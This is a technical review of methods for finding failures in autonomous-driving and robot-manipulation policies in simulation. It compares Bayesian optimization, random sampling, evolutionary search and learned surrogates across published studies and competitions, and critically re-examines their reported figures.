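The newest comparison of this kind, *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026), tested cross-entropy against a reinforcement learning agent that drives the attacking car. It included neither BO nor random sampling. In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane highway, the agent caused 155 failures on average and cross-entropy 118. But each of the agent's simulations took more than three times as long, so cross-entropy found about 2.5 times as many failures per hour. In a single lane of cars, cross-entropy also found more failures per sample, with 528 in 1,000 against the agent's 104. More than half of cross-entropy's samples were failures in that scenario, so it may well have been easy for random sampling too.

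Scenic also lets a tester use different samplers for different parameters. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives the example of drawing the colours of two cars at random while BO chooses the distance between them. The GP then models only the distance, and the colours act as noise. This is an easy way to keep the dimension low if the tester knows which parameters have little effect.

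### More risky scenes, but fewer per hour

In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used random sampling, Halton sampling and Bayesian optimization in the same experiment. They tested a camera-based neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator, together with an emergency brake. They varied seven parameters: the road segment, rain, cloud, time of day, traffic density, whether the cameras were blurred, and whether they were partly blocked.

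They also built a *neighbourhood sampler*, which has no surrogate. It samples at random until it finds a risky scene, tries several similar scenes, and then goes back to random sampling. Each method generated 250 scenes. The last column gives the number of risky scenes divided by the total running time.

| Sampler | Share of risky scenes | Total minutes | Risky scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
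| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Neighbourhood | 83% | 332 | 38 |
| BO | 92% | 897 | 15 |

BO found the largest share of risky scenes but only half as many per hour as random sampling. The simulations don't account for the extra time, more than two minutes per scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the delay to the GP's poor scaling, but a GP with a few hundred data points should take seconds to fit, so a better implementation could probably remove most of it.

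BO also had two advantages that the table doesn't show. It started with results from the random sampler that aren't counted in its 250 scenes. It also had to keep each new scene close to the previous one because of limits on how fast conditions could change, such as 5 percentage points of rain between scenes. A search limited in this way tends to stay in a risky region once it reaches one. The random and Halton samplers drew from the full ranges every time, so some of BO's lead may come from these limits rather than from its surrogate.

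"Risky" is also a looser standard than failure. The risk score adds an estimated chance of collision to a penalty for traffic violations, and two thirds of random scenes were above the threshold. Far fewer scenes contained an actual violation, and by that count the neighbourhood sampler came first, ahead of BO and Halton sampling.

*ANTI-CARLA* (2022) also used the neighbourhood sampler, this time to test Learning by Cheating, a policy that drives from camera images. It supports BO, but its published comparison covers only random and neighbourhood sampling, with four parameters for weather, time of day and traffic. In 100 scenes per town, the policy failed in 17 and 13 random scenes in the two towns, compared with 27 and 21 neighbourhood scenes. The neighbourhood sampler ran somewhat slower but found about 30 percent more failures per hour. Simply testing near known failures can therefore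 provide part of the improvement expected from a surrogate model.

ANTI-CARLA also ran the same 100 random scenes on another policy, Transfuser, which failed in 23 of them, compared with 13 for Learning by Cheating. The comparison is fair because the scenes were not chosen to exploit either policy. Scenes that BO had selected for one policy's weaknesses would make the other look better than it is.

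### Attacks on what the car perceives

BO has also done well when the falsifier changes an object's appearance instead of the traffic. *Adv3D* (2023) searches for vehicle shapes that confuse a self-driving system. BO reduced detection accuracy from 98.7 to 50.3 percent with 100 simulations. Random search reduced it to 52.4 percent with 500, so BO did slightly better in a fifth of the computing time. The gap was wider for the error in predicting vehicles' movements, which rose from 4.70 to 7.87 with BO and to 6.10 with random search. Trying all 746 shapes in a library raised the prediction error to 7.91, almost the same as BO.

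These figures measure how strong the worst attack was, not how often attacks caused crashes. If a detection accuracy of 55 percent is already enough to cause a crash, random search might have found a failure as soon as Bayesian optimization did.

BO loses its main advantage when the tester has access to the policy's internals. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) searched for visual patterns that make a car steer off course, running BO and a gradient-based search for 1,000 iterations each. The gradient-based search was significantly more successful and took less computing time. A gradient shows how to change every parameter at once, whereas BO has to infer a direction from the scores of the patterns it has tried.

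Recent work on end-to-end policies, which turn camera images directly into a driving plan, takes the same approach. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a fast neural copy of the policy and uses gradients through the copy to find dangerous manoeuvres. Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per policy, plus 70 to render them. The paper estimates that a gradient-free search on the real policy would take about 4,300 GPU-hours, because every candidate would need rendering.

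### The size of the advantage

If a share p of random scenarios fails, no falsifier can find more than 1/p times as many failures as random sampling in the same number of simulations. In line with this limit, BO's measured advantage was largest where random or Sobol sampling found the fewest failures, and small in the CARLA experiment, where most random scenes counted as risky. The number of parameters changes along with the failure rate in these studies, so they can't separate the two effects.

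| Study | Parameters | Simulations per search | Random or Sobol | BO | Ratio of BO to random | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondelli, car in front | 2 | 75 | 0 collisions | 12 collisions | Undefined | Unknown |
| Mondelli, car behind | 2 | 75 | 2 collisions | 16 collisions | 8.0 | About 38 |
| Mondelli, car front right | 2 | 75 | 9 collisions | 26 collisions | 2.9 | 8.3 |
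| Awasthi | 3 | Up to 150 | Both failure types in 99.6% of runs (calculated) | Both types in 50 to 100% of runs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gangopadhyay | 4 | 22 plotted | Not run | At least 5 collisions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ramakrishna | 7 | 250 | 165 risky scenes | 230 risky scenes | 1.4 (0.5 per hour) | 1.5 |
| Osikowicz | 461 | Worth 100 at full rate | Highest regret | Regret area 36.7% better, with cheap simulations | No failure counts | Unknown |

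## Driving policies tested with evolutionary search and neural surrogates

In tests of driving policies, evolutionary search has clearly beaten random sampling when failures were very rare, but not when the budget allowed only a few generations. A learned surrogate can make up for a small budget by predicting which scenarios are worth simulating. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and most count failures or types of failure. In a study that measured how well the failures covered the failing region, random sampling did at least as well as evolutionary search.

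### Screening candidates before simulation

An ordinary evolutionary falsifier simulates every scenario it creates. With a surrogate, it can create many more and simulate only the most promising. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021) presents AutoFuzz, a tool that works this way. For each generation, AutoFuzz trains a small neural network on all past simulations to predict whether a scenario will cause a new traffic violation. The network ranks the next candidates, and AutoFuzz simulates the top 50 or so.

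In one hypothetical generation, the falsifier combines and mutates earlier scenarios to create 400 candidates, 20 of which would make the policy fail. It can run only 50 simulations, so it simulates the 50 candidates that the network ranks highest.

| | Would fail | Would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Discarded | 8 | 342 | 350 |

The 50 simulations find 12 failures. Picking 50 of the 400 candidates at random would find 2.5 on average. Simulating the other 350 would find eight more failures, but would take about 44 simulations per failure, compared with about four in the top 50.

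Each of the network's 38 false alarms uses one simulation, but the result becomes training data that helps correct the network. The falsifier never simulates the eight failures the network missed, so no training data corrects those errors and the network may keep rejecting similar scenarios.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of a failure that a surrogate could easily miss. The policy under test made a right turn behind another car, which hid a pedestrian. It hit the pedestrian when the leading car drove at 3 m/s, but not at 2 or 4 m/s. A surrogate trained on the two safe speeds would probably predict that 3 m/s is safe too.

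AutoFuzz also uses the network to improve candidates. If the network does not predict with high confidence that a candidate will fail, AutoFuzz calculates how the prediction changes with each parameter and shifts the parameters to raise the predicted likelihood of failure. This needs gradients only from the surrogate network, so the policy can remain a black box. It adds about 10 seconds per generation, which is negligible compared with 40 seconds for each of the 50 simulations.

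### Five generations in two hours

Screening should help most when simulations are slow. *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization* (Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) tested Pylot, a driving system made of several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. Each simulation took 5 to 10 minutes, and each search had a two-hour limit. The aim was to make Pylot violate as many of six requirements as possible, such as staying in the lane, obeying traffic lights and avoiding pedestrians.

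SAMOTA alternates between two searches that run on surrogates. The global search fits a Gaussian process (GP), a polynomial and a simple neural network for each requirement that the policy has not yet violated. It evolves scenarios using a weighted average of the three models' predictions, then simulates the scenario with the worst predicted result for the policy and the one on which the three predictions differ most.

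Suppose the three models predict safety margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 m for one scenario, and 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2 m for another. The first has the lower average, so it is the better candidate for a failure. The second has a spread of 1.1 m, so simulating it would show which model is wrong. Simulating scenarios where the models disagree lets SAMOTA correct some of its misses, but not those where all three models wrongly agree that a scenario is safe.

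The local search takes the worst 20 percent of past scenarios, groups neighbouring ones into clusters and fits a separate surrogate to each cluster. In a preliminary experiment, this worked much better than fitting one surrogate to all of them. The type of surrogate made no significant difference once the scenarios were clustered, so a GP had no clear advantage over a polynomial.

Haq and colleagues ran SAMOTA, random search, and two evolutionary algorithms without surrogates (MOSA and FITEST) 20 times each. The A12 column compares the share of requirements violated with the share violated under random search, and 0.5 means no difference.

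| Method | A12 against random search | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| FITEST | 0.52 | No (p = 0.41) |
| MOSA | 0.56 | No (p = 0.23) |
| SAMOTA, no earlier data | 0.81 | Yes |
| SAMOTA, with 587 earlier simulations | 0.82 | Yes |

MOSA and FITEST completed only about five generations in two hours. At six scenarios per generation, that is roughly 30 simulations, so evolution had little time to improve on the random scenarios it started from. SAMOTA completed more than 800 generations in the same time because most of them ran on surrogates. Haq and colleagues expect SAMOTA's lead to shrink if the other algorithms get much more time.

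Without earlier data, SAMOTA trailed MOSA for the first 40 minutes, which Haq and colleagues attribute to inaccurate surrogate predictions. The version with data from 587 earlier simulations avoided this delay, but those simulations would take 49 to 98 hours at 5 to 10 minutes each, which the two-hour budget doesn't include. The fair comparison therefore uses the version without them, which did about as well as the other version by the end.

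This is good evidence for surrogates on a small budget, but it comes from a single driving system. Later work has reused the method without repeating the experiment. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) re-implemented SAMOTA but replaced the violation thresholds with the scores of a randomly generated candidate. Its version therefore searches for better scores rather than failures as defined here.

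Surrogates of this kind also need a compact description of the scenario. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), which introduced MORLOT, left SAMOTA out of its comparison because the study's tests were sequences of up to 2,500 actions. It described accurate surrogates as unrealistic for inputs that long. The paper reported that MORLOT beat random search, a result that Giamattei and colleagues later traced to undercounted crashes in the random baseline.

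### What the neural network adds in AutoFuzz

Zhong and colleagues used faster simulations and ran more of them. Their four CARLA scenarios had 26 or 47 parameters. They ran each method six times, usually with 500 simulations to collect training data and 700 for the search. They counted two violations as distinct only if enough of their parameters differed by a large enough amount. AutoFuzz found 10 to 39 percent more distinct violations than the best competing method in each scenario.

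All the competing methods in this comparison were evolutionary, so AutoFuzz's 10 to 39 percent advantage is over those methods, not over random sampling. Random sampling appears only in a smaller experiment that removed or replaced parts of AutoFuzz one at a time. In that experiment, AutoFuzz found more violations with the neural network than without it, and more when a genetic algorithm proposed the candidates than when random sampling did.

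Violations were also common in these tests. AutoFuzz found 147 to 672 different violations in each of the four scenarios, on a policy that drives from camera images. If these counts cover all 1,200 simulations, 12 to 56 percent of them produced a new violation. Random sampling might have found many violations too, so it would have been a useful baseline in the main comparison.

Some of AutoFuzz's lead comes from a simple filter that rejects scenarios too similar to earlier violations. In one scenario, 100 percent of the violations were distinct for AutoFuzz and for another method with this filter, compared with 42, 22 and 10 percent for the three methods without it. A tester could add the same filter to random sampling without training a network.

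The filter can also be too strict. When Zhong and colleagues required violations to differ in three quarters of their parameters, AutoFuzz found between 0 and 26 in 300 simulations, down from between 35 and 173. The ranking of methods mostly stayed the same, but the number of "unique" failures depends heavily on the threshold the tester chooses.

### Rare crashes and the AV-Fuzzer result

The clearest win for evolutionary search came in 2020 from *AV-FUZZER*, by Li, Li and colleagues, which used no surrogate. It tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Each scenario was a sequence of manoeuvres by the surrounding cars, such as changing lane or accelerating to a given speed.

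AV-Fuzzer scores each scenario by the smallest value of

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop comfortably. If the gap is 30 m and the car needs 25 m, δ is 5 m. A genetic algorithm looks for manoeuvres that reduce δ. When it finds a near miss, a local search tries variations of that scenario. If progress stalls, AV-Fuzzer generates 1,000 random scenarios, compares them with past ones without simulating them, and restarts from the most different.

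Li and colleagues compared it with random manoeuvres and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning. Each method had 10 hours on a freeway and 10 on an urban road, enough for about 333 simulations in total at 3.6 minutes each.

| Method | Violations in 20 hours | Types found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 13 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5 | 2 |
| Random | 1 | 1 |

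AV-Fuzzer deliberately searches around near misses, so the 13 violations it found are not all independent. Li and colleagues sorted them into five types by cause. In one type, another car overtakes Apollo and cuts in, and Apollo hits it from behind because it fails to predict the cut-in.

The types of violation found are stronger evidence for AV-Fuzzer than the number of violations. AV-Fuzzer found all five types within its first 20 hours, while random testing found only one type in 200 hours, or about 3,300 simulations. If none of those simulations exposed the other four types, their combined failure volume is below about 0.0009 with 95 percent confidence. Random testing would then need more than 1,100 simulations on average to find even one of the four, whereas AV-Fuzzer found all four in about 333. Its next 180 hours produced 46 more violations but no new types.

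Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the exact ratio between the methods is uncertain. But they report finding violations about 1.8 times as fast with the local search, which suggests that much of the gain came from testing cases similar to known near misses, as the neighbourhood sampler does.

AV-Fuzzer did much worse when Zhong and colleagues adapted it for their comparison. In CARLA, it found fewer distinct violations in 1,200 simulations than a plain genetic algorithm with the duplicate filter found in the 500 used for training data. On a later version of Apollo, it found 16 in 240 simulations, while AutoFuzz found 76. Zhong and colleagues attribute these results to AV-Fuzzer's low mutation rate, a local search that starts from mutated copies of one scenario, and restarts from scenarios that are too similar to one another.

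The two results are compatible. Searching closely around one near miss helps when failures are so rare that any near miss is valuable, but it wastes simulations on repeats of the same failure when failures are common and only different ones count.

### Many failures from one corner

A search can find many failures and still miss most of the region where the policy fails. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) examined this problem in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, using an automated valet parking system. A pedestrian walks out from behind an obstacle as the car drives to its parking space. The tests vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking.

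The search used NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm that optimizes several scores at once. The two scores here were how close the car came to the pedestrian and its speed at that moment. NSGA-II gives the highest rank to scenarios that no other scenario *dominates*, meaning that no other scenario is at least as dangerous on both scores and more dangerous on at least one. These scenarios form the *Pareto front*.

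Suppose the car fails if it passes within 1 m of the pedestrian at more than 1 m/s. In scenario A, it passes at 0.2 m and 2.5 m/s, and in scenario B, at 0.8 m and 1.2 m/s. Both are failures, but A dominates B, so NSGA-II is more likely to build the next generation from A. Over many generations, the search moves towards the most dangerous failures and away from milder ones.

Sorokin and colleagues argue that a search that converges on the Pareto front can't cover the failing region, because the front has fewer dimensions. With two scores, the failing outcomes fill an area, while the front is at most a curve along its edge. In the space of scenario parameters, the failing region has three dimensions and the scenarios on the front have at most two.

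We need an experiment to tell whether the search covers the region well in practice. The dimensions alone don't show this, because any finite set of tests, including a random sample, has dimension zero. The search also finds failures on its way to the front.

Sorokin and colleagues simulated a grid of 15,625 scenarios to map the failing region. They measured the average distance from each failing grid scenario to the nearest failure a search found, so a lower number means better coverage. They ran each method ten times with 2,000 simulations per run, under three definitions of failure. The last column is calculated from the share of the grid that failed, assuming an iteration is a batch of 40 simulations, the size of NSGA-II's population.

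| Definition of failure | Share of grid failing | Coverage distance, NSGA-II | Coverage distance, random | First failure (iteration), NSGA-II | First failure, random | First failure, random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest | 3.6% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Narrowest | 0.4% | 0.44 | 0.27 | 3.4 | 10 | 6.8 |

Random sampling covered the failing region significantly better than NSGA-II under the two wider definitions of failure. Under the narrowest, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In one run with the widest definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89, but NSGA-II's were clustered, while the random ones were spread across the region. Adding a diversity score and some fresh random scenarios to each generation improved NSGA-II's coverage, but it still didn't beat random sampling.

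Sorokin and colleagues also conclude that NSGA-II finds the first failure faster than random search, but this is less certain than it appears from the reported means. With 3.6 percent of scenarios failing, 77 percent of random searches should find a failure within their first 40 simulations, so the reported mean of five iterations looks far too high. Compared with the figures expected for random search, NSGA-II has a clear lead only under the narrowest definition of failure, where it needs about half as many simulations.

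The coverage result probably depends on having only three parameters, because a sample of 89 failures can outline a region in three dimensions but not in 25. Sorokin and colleagues also cite two earlier driving studies that disagree about diversity. In one, random search generated more diverse tests than NSGA-II, and in the other, a genetic algorithm did better than random search.

*TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of disturbances that degrade performance a lot while changing the input as little as possible. Converging on the Pareto front is an advantage here because the front is the goal of the search. Where the front was broad, the area under the curve of front scenarios found was 0.704 for Pareto search and 0.510 for random search. Pareto search therefore suits testers who want the mildest disturbances that badly degrade performance, but there is less reason to use it to find everywhere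 a policy fails.

### Generating roads in the SBFT competition

In the yearly competition at the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT), tools competed to generate roads that make a car leave its lane. Each road was a sequence of points on a flat map of 200 by 200 m, and it could not cross itself or turn too sharply. Group MMM's *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!* reports that the group's own genetic algorithm did well in the 2021 edition.

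*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition's third edition, which tested two driving policies. BeamNG.AI is given the whole road in advance and drives at up to 70 km/h. DAVE-2 is a neural network that steers from camera images at up to 25 km/h. Each tool had six runs on BeamNG.AI and five on DAVE-2, with three hours per run.

The ranking rewarded tools for finding varied failures. The organizers described each failure by four features, such as the sharpest curve and the variation in steering angle, and divided each feature into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. For each policy, they took the cells that any tool reached in any run and calculated the share that each tool reached. A tool's score was the sum of its shares for the two policies. The table gives averages per run. The number of roads driven is calculated from the number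 of tests and the share that were valid.

| Tool | Final score | BeamNG.AI: roads driven | BeamNG.AI: failures | DAVE-2: roads driven | DAVE-2: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 0.222 | 266 | 43.3 | 129 | 6.0 |
| RIGAA | 0.151 | 305 | 30.3 | 178 | 4.2 |
| WOGAN | 0.070 | 399 | 22.8 | 278 | 0.4 |
| EvoMBT | 0.062 | 295 | 13.5 | 161 | 1.4 |
| RoadSign | 0.040 | 220 | 1.8 | 102 | 2.4 |
| Spirale | 0.006 | 341 | 0.8 | 187 | 0.2 |

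CRAG, which came first, builds each road from a combinatorial model whose parameters determine the road's lengths and curvatures. Combinatorial testing systematically tries combinations of a few possible values for each parameter. RIGAA, in second place, combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. WOGAN, in third, generates roads with a generative adversarial network, a neural model that learns to produce new examples.

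WOGAN tested more valid roads than any other tool, but on BeamNG.AI, 6 percent of its valid roads caused a failure, compared with 16 percent of CRAG's. Biagiola and colleagues say that WOGAN was less effective because more than 45 percent of its roads were invalid, but its selection of valid roads was the larger problem.

Biagiola and colleagues attribute WOGAN's third place mainly to its results on DAVE-2, where it found only 0.4 failures per run. However, the two score columns in their ranking are probably swapped. Switching them back makes the order of the tools on each policy match the order of their failure counts exactly, and WOGAN's third place then comes from its results on BeamNG.AI. The final scores stay the same because each is the sum of the two columns.

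None of the six tools was a plain random generator, so the competition can't show whether any of them beats random sampling. It does show that a neural network trained to generate roads can lose to a systematic method under the same time limit. Part of CRAG's success may come from describing roads by length and curvature, since input format mattered more than the optimizer in several earlier experiments. Randomly sampling CRAG's parameters would test this.

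CRAG also won the next edition, ahead of AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle, according to *SBFT 2024 CPS Tool Competition Report* (2024). AmbieGenVAE, which learns a compact representation of roads and searches within it, was slightly better than CRAG on BeamNG.AI, but CRAG was far ahead on DAVE-2. OptAngle found the most failures on BeamNG.AI, but they were less varied.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later edition of the self-driving track, in which tools prioritize existing tests instead of generating new roads. The tools must still predict which tests are worth running, as a surrogate does when it screens candidates, but the track no longer compares ways of searching for new failures.

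## Manipulation policies

Robot-arm policies often fail in a third or more of randomly drawn scenes, so random sampling tends to find a first failure within a few rollouts. In most published comparisons, guided search has found more failures than random sampling, or more varied ones, but these searches used evolutionary methods, decision trees or neural networks. Gaussian processes seem to be rare in tests of vision-language-action models, and direct comparisons of Bayesian optimization with random sampling on manipulation failures are hard to find.

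### When scenes that always fail don't count

The bowl study by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the result for random sampling depends on the range of scenes and the definition of failure. They tested three VLAs, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on tasks from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten pick-and-place tasks. The budget was 800 scenes with four rollouts each, and they ran every search three times.

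They counted only *feasibly adversarial* scenes, where the policy fails at least once and succeeds at least once in four rollouts. They excluded scenes where it fails all four times because they wanted successful rollouts for retraining the policy.

The main comparison has three methods. Near-default random sampling draws each parameter from a normal distribution around its default value, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (2 cm for an object's position, if positions are in metres). CMA-ES starts from the same distribution and optimizes only for high failure rates. Q-DEG, the new method, also uses CMA-ES but rewards variety.

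Q-DEG takes the VLA's internal activations at the start of a rollout and compresses them to two numbers, which assign the scene to a cell in a 100 × 100 grid. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero and rises as high-failure scenes land there. The score passed to CMA-ES is the scene's failure rate minus its cell's threshold. If the first scene in a cell has a failure rate of 0.75, it scores 0.75. After ten such scenes the threshold is 0.49, so another one scores only 0.26, which steers the search toward other cells.

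Near-default sampling did poorly on the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, because it stayed close to scenes they handle well. Plain CMA-ES generally found about as many qualifying scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few layouts. Q-DEG found more than CMA-ES on π0.5, the hardest model to break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that varied scenes help the search reach unusual failures.

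They also tried uniform sampling over the full range of every parameter. The table compares the results with the calculated number of scenes that would qualify if a tester repeated the default scenes 800 times.

| VLA | Success rate on default scenes | Qualifying scenes, uniform sampling | Qualifying scenes, repeating the defaults (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 0 | Up to 98 |
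| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 29 | Up to 115 |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 179 | Up to 50 |

Uniform sampling scored zero on π0-FAST because the model failed too often. A uniform draw moves all 25 parameters away from their defaults at once, and the model then fails every time. If every failure counted, the failure volume would be close to 1, and no falsifier could do noticeably better than random sampling.

The last column follows from the definition. If the policy fails in a scene with probability q, the scene qualifies with probability

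1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴

A scene's chance of qualifying is 87.5 percent at q = 0.5 but still 11 percent at q = 0.03, so a scene that the policy handles well can qualify through one unlucky rollout. The calculated counts assume failures are spread evenly over the ten tasks and would be lower otherwise. Even so, sampling the full range may well find fewer qualifying scenes on two of the models than not searching at all.

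This scoring would also cause trouble for BO. If a BO run on π0-FAST began with a batch of uniform samples, every scene in the batch would probably score zero, and the surrogate would have nothing to learn from. CMA-ES avoided this by starting at the default scene, which may explain much of its lead over uniform sampling. Random sampling with a spread between 0.02 and the full range would be a useful control and might do much better than either extreme.

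To compare the methods another way, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on each method's successful rollouts, then tested it on the default tasks and on held-out scenes from the three main methods. Its average success rate rose from 67.2 percent before fine-tuning to 68.7 percent with data from near-default sampling, 75.7 percent with uniform sampling, 79.1 percent with CMA-ES and 80.9 percent with Q-DEG. Uniform sampling came fairly close to the guided methods on this model, although none of the test scenes came from it.

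### Decision trees against random sampling

The most direct evidence for surrogates in VLA testing comes from *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which tested four VLAs on picking up a single object. A scenario consists of the object (one of seven, such as an apple or a sponge), its position on the table and its orientation. Each method ran 200 tests, repeated ten times.

Their surrogates are a single decision tree and a random forest, which they retrain after every test. Before the first failure and the first success, the falsifier uses adaptive random testing, choosing the candidate farthest from all earlier tests. After that, one version draws random candidates, sorts them from farthest to nearest, and runs the first one that the model expects to fail. Another version gives each candidate the score

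α × predicted failure probability + (1 − α) × distance

where the distance is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α grows from near 0 to 0.85 over the run. Suppose candidate A has a failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.3, while candidate B has 0.4 and 0.9. Halfway through, α is 0.5 and B wins by 0.65 to 0.55. Near the end, α is 0.85 and A wins by about 0.73 to 0.48.

The table shows the median share of tests that failed. The last column is the limit of 1/p that applies to any falsifier.

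| VLA | Random | Adaptive random testing | Best forest-guided version | Ratio to random | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The gains on the first three models are much too large to be due to chance. The failure rate in a run of 200 random tests on GR00T-N1.6 has a standard deviation of only 3.4 percentage points. Choosing the best version after seeing the results exaggerates the gains a little, but even the weakest guided version beat random sampling by 11 to 27 points on these models.

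Adaptive random testing was barely better than random sampling, as the theory of even spacing predicts. The surrogate must therefore account for nearly all of the gain in the version that draws its candidates at random. The version with the weighted score also generates some candidates near earlier failures, which could explain part of its gain.

None of this makes the first failure come sooner, because the surrogate can't be trained until a test has failed. Random sampling finds that first failure after two or three tests on GR00T-N1.6. Kanwal and colleagues describe VLA failures as sparse, but 36 to 95 percent of the tests in their random baseline failed.

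The number of failures also grew more than their variety. On GR00T-N1.6, the forest that sorts candidates by distance raised the number of failures per run from about 71 to 131, but the share of table positions that failing rollouts reached rose only from 78 to 83 percent. This version exposed failures on 85 percent of the seven kinds of object, compared with 96 percent for random sampling. The weighted score exposed failures on 97 percent of them, with a failure rate of 62.8 percent.

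Kanwal and colleagues report that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped" from 64.4 to 34.7 percent. Both figures are for the same policy, which faced harder tests the second time. To estimate the policy's reliability, a tester should use the 64.4 percent figure.

With so few parameters, a GP might have done as well as the forest, although it would need a kernel that can handle object types. The result is weak evidence about a scene with 25 parameters, where a few hundred tests may not be enough to train any surrogate.

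### Mapping the failure boundary

Some testers want to know where a policy starts to fail, which requires a different kind of search. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested a scripted pick-and-place controller on a simulated Franka arm. Kim varied eight parameters, including the object's mass, size and friction, errors in the arm's joint positions, and the number of obstacles.

The method first simulates 10,000 scenarios from a Latin hypercube design. It then divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and finds the bins where the controller succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. It draws the other 10,000 scenarios from the ranges that these bins span.

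The controller failed in 6,668 of the first 10,000 scenarios, which were sampled evenly, and in 3,615 of the second 10,000, which came from the focused stage. The focused stage found far fewer failures, but its purpose was to improve a risk model, a logistic regression that predicts the chance of failure from the parameters.

Kim scores the risk model by its *AUC*, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.754 with Latin hypercube sampling and 0.780 with two-stage sampling.

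This is weak evidence for focused sampling. Kim describes the comparison as using 20,000 simulations per method, but the figure of 0.754 seems to come from the first 10,000 alone, which would mean the two-stage model had twice as much data. The two figures also seem to come from different sets of scenarios, and the same model's AUC can change with the mix of easy and hard cases. A third figure, 0.760 for sampling only near the boundary, is an estimate rather than a measurement.

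The section with these figures is titled "Comparison with Random Search and Bayesian Optimization", but it describes no BO run. *ROBOGATE* therefore provides no evidence on whether BO beats random sampling.

Its results do suggest a fairly low effective dimension. Friction had by far the largest effect in the risk model, followed by mass and joint error. The number of obstacles, the object's shape and the position of its centre of mass had no statistically significant effect. Friction and mass also interact. The fitted boundary, where the controller succeeds half the time, is

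friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

for an object of mass m in kilograms. A 100 g object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43 and a 1 kg object needs 0.82, although Kim gives the second figure as 0.62. The second sampling stage treats each parameter separately, so it can only draw a box around this curve. A surrogate that models the parameters together could follow the curve itself.

The choice of scenarios also matters here. The same kind of scripted controller succeeded in all 68 of *ROBOGATE*'s hand-designed industrial scenarios but in only 33 percent of the Latin hypercube scenarios. Seven VLAs failed all 68, including a version of GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65 percent of LIBERO-Spatial trials in another simulator. They probably failed because the new simulator's images and physics differ from those in training. Any falsifier would find a failure in these VLAs on its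 first attempt, so searching over scenarios would add little.

A GP does guide the tests of Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, but its goal is also an accurate map. They write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals change over time. An example is that the gripper must come within 5 cm of a cube in at most one second. Their GP predicts the safety margin across the scenario space, and the next test is the scenario with the highest value of

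α × (estimated error)² + (1 − α) × σ²

The σ² term is the GP's variance. To estimate the error, the method leaves out each past test in turn, refits the GP and checks how well it predicts the missing margin. It assigns each untried scenario the error of the nearest past test. Unlike the lower confidence bound, this rule does not favor low margins, so it tests successes that the GP predicts poorly as readily as near misses.

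One study compared Gaussian process (GP)-guided testing with random sampling and an evenly spaced design on three simulated tasks with one or two parameters. It scored each method by the fitted model's average error on 1,000 other scenarios. Random sampling generally did worst. On the reaching task, GP-guided tests gave the best model for most test budgets, though they had no clear lead over even spacing with 10 to 30 tests. On a task where a learned policy slides a puck to a target, they needed 50 to 60 tests to catch up with even spacing and then overtook it.

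The sliding task also shows why a map can be useful. Innes and Ramamoorthy made the table more slippery than it had been in training. As expected, the policy overshot targets near the far edge, but the map also showed an unexpected failure region in one corner, where the arm hit the puck too hard and couldn't get behind it to correct the shot. They don't report how many failures each method found, so their results don't show that a better map helps find more failures.

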